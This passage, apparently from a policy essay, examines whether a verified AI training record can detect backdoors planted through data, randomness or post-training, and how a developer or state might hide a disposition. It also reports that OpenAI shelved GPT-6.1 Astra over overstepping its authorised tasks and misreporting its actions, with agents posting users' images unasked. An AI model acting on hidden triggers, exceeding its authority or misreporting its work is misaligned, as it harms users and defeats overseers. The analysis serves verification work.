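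If the developer had left the documents out of the record, the verifier's chance of detecting them would depend on how the developer had spread them across training segments. Suppose the verifier re-ran 300 of 10,000 segments. If the documents were in 250 different segments, the verifier would almost certainly re-run at least one of those, but the effect of a single document might be within the tolerance for hardware noise. If they were all in one segment, the verifier would probably never re-run it.

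A developer could also use the random numbers in training to hide a behaviour in the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed that, for certain learning algorithms, someone who controls only the randomness can do this in a way that nobody can detect from the data and the weights. Calculating the random seed from the data removes most of that control, in addition to preventing forged transcripts.

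Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more hopeful result about backdoors planted through data. If an attacker teaches a model a secret rule for when to misbehave, using only the answers in its training examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can reconstruct the rule. This is because any procedure that teaches the rule to the model would also teach it to a second model, which the defender can train. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

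A defender normally struggles to obtain examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the behaviour. A complete transcript already contains them, but the verifier would have to recognise which answers were malicious. The proof doesn't cover rules that reach the model through the randomness, through direct changes to the weights or through training inputs designed around the secret. Derived seeds and exact re-running would address the first two routes but not the third, because the record could be true and the training genuine even if the inputs were designed this way.

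Post-training poses a similar sampling problem because it can greatly shape a model's dispositions with a small share of the total computation. By DeepSeek's figures for V3, everything after pre-training took about 4% of the chip-hours, so only about 13 of 300 checks spread evenly over the computation would fall there. Newer models may spend a larger share on reinforcement learning, but the decisive part can still be short. If Jose and Stastny's 24 steps were part of a 100,000-step run, a random sample of 300 steps would have a 7% chance of including any of them.

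Sampling each stage separately would help, but the verifier may be able to do better by repeating all of post-training, which is relatively short. Repeating V3's later stages would take 1,000 chips about five days, provided the verifier could reproduce the model's generated attempts as well as the gradient steps.

### When a developer misjudges its own model

The companies that train frontier models have more information about them than any rival could expect to get, and the models still surprise them. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and reporting what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

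Internal tests revealed these faults, and none of the press reports mentions an earlier warning from anyone who had examined the training data. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI intended to investigate the root cause, so it evidently did not yet know which part of the training was responsible. The same article reports that the company had found more than 50 cases of its agents posting users' images on photo-sharing sites, behavior that also came to light only after the agents had acted.

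If OpenAI could not foresee how its own model would behave, a rival studying the same record in a sealed cluster would seem to have little chance of foreseeing it. The rival could not ask the engineers why they chose a reward, and would not know about the failed runs that shaped their judgement.

A rival would have some advantages, though. Developers study their data mainly to make a model more useful, and commercial deadlines limit how long they can look for trouble, whereas a verifier would have no other purpose. In this case, the training objective may have contained a clue. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had become better at avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up before a task was complete. A sceptical reader who found rewards for persisting despite obstacles might have guessed that the model would also overstep the limits on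 its authority. That guess is easier to make in hindsight, and OpenAI had not confirmed any such cause.

The case is better evidence for testing models than against keeping training records. OpenAI's tests found the faults before release, and a rival with access to the weights could have run similar ones. The record becomes useful again once a model fails a test. For example, when Anthropic trained the model after Claude Opus 4.7, it omitted the training that had caused some of Opus 4.7's dishonesty.

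Most of a training record may also be little help in judging how a model behaves. Engadget reports that OpenAI plans to replace its shelved model by keeping the same base model and using reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The two models could then have identical pre-training records, even if only one of them is fit for release.

### What a record can still rule out

A complete record can rule out some dispositions that need a specific cause. A model cannot learn to obey a random 20-character password unless that password influenced its training. The verifier would not know the password, but it could have a program search all the declared data for unusual strings that repeatedly precede unusual behaviour. If the search found none, and re-running had confirmed the record, a simple backdoor like this would be very unlikely. The studies of subliminal learning described above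 covered general preferences and do not show that number lists can convey a password. A cautious verifier would still want the transcripts of any models that generated data.

Even a complete training record cannot rule out a tendency to deceive. Such a tendency might come from ordinary text about people who lie, from a badly designed reward, or from a combination of factors that nobody thought to test. The verifier can only look for likely causes and test the model under conditions where those causes might lead it to deceive.

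Rival states worry about deliberate deception as well as accidents, and a verified training record also makes deception harder. A developer that can neither falsify the data nor edit the weights can plant a hidden disposition only by finding training material that produces it and still looks innocent. Ye and colleagues' automated search shows that such material exists, since experts often failed to predict its effects. But finding it takes repeated training and testing, and the effect must survive the rest of post-training.

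A state trying to plant a hidden loyalty in a model therefore also has trouble predicting what training will do. Jose and Stastny meant their documents to make a model safer and got the opposite result, and the state could be just as wrong. Unlike the verifier, however, it can keep trying in private until a model behaves as it wants. Each attempt might be a fine-tuning run of a few dozen steps, too small to stand out in any account of a data centre's computation.
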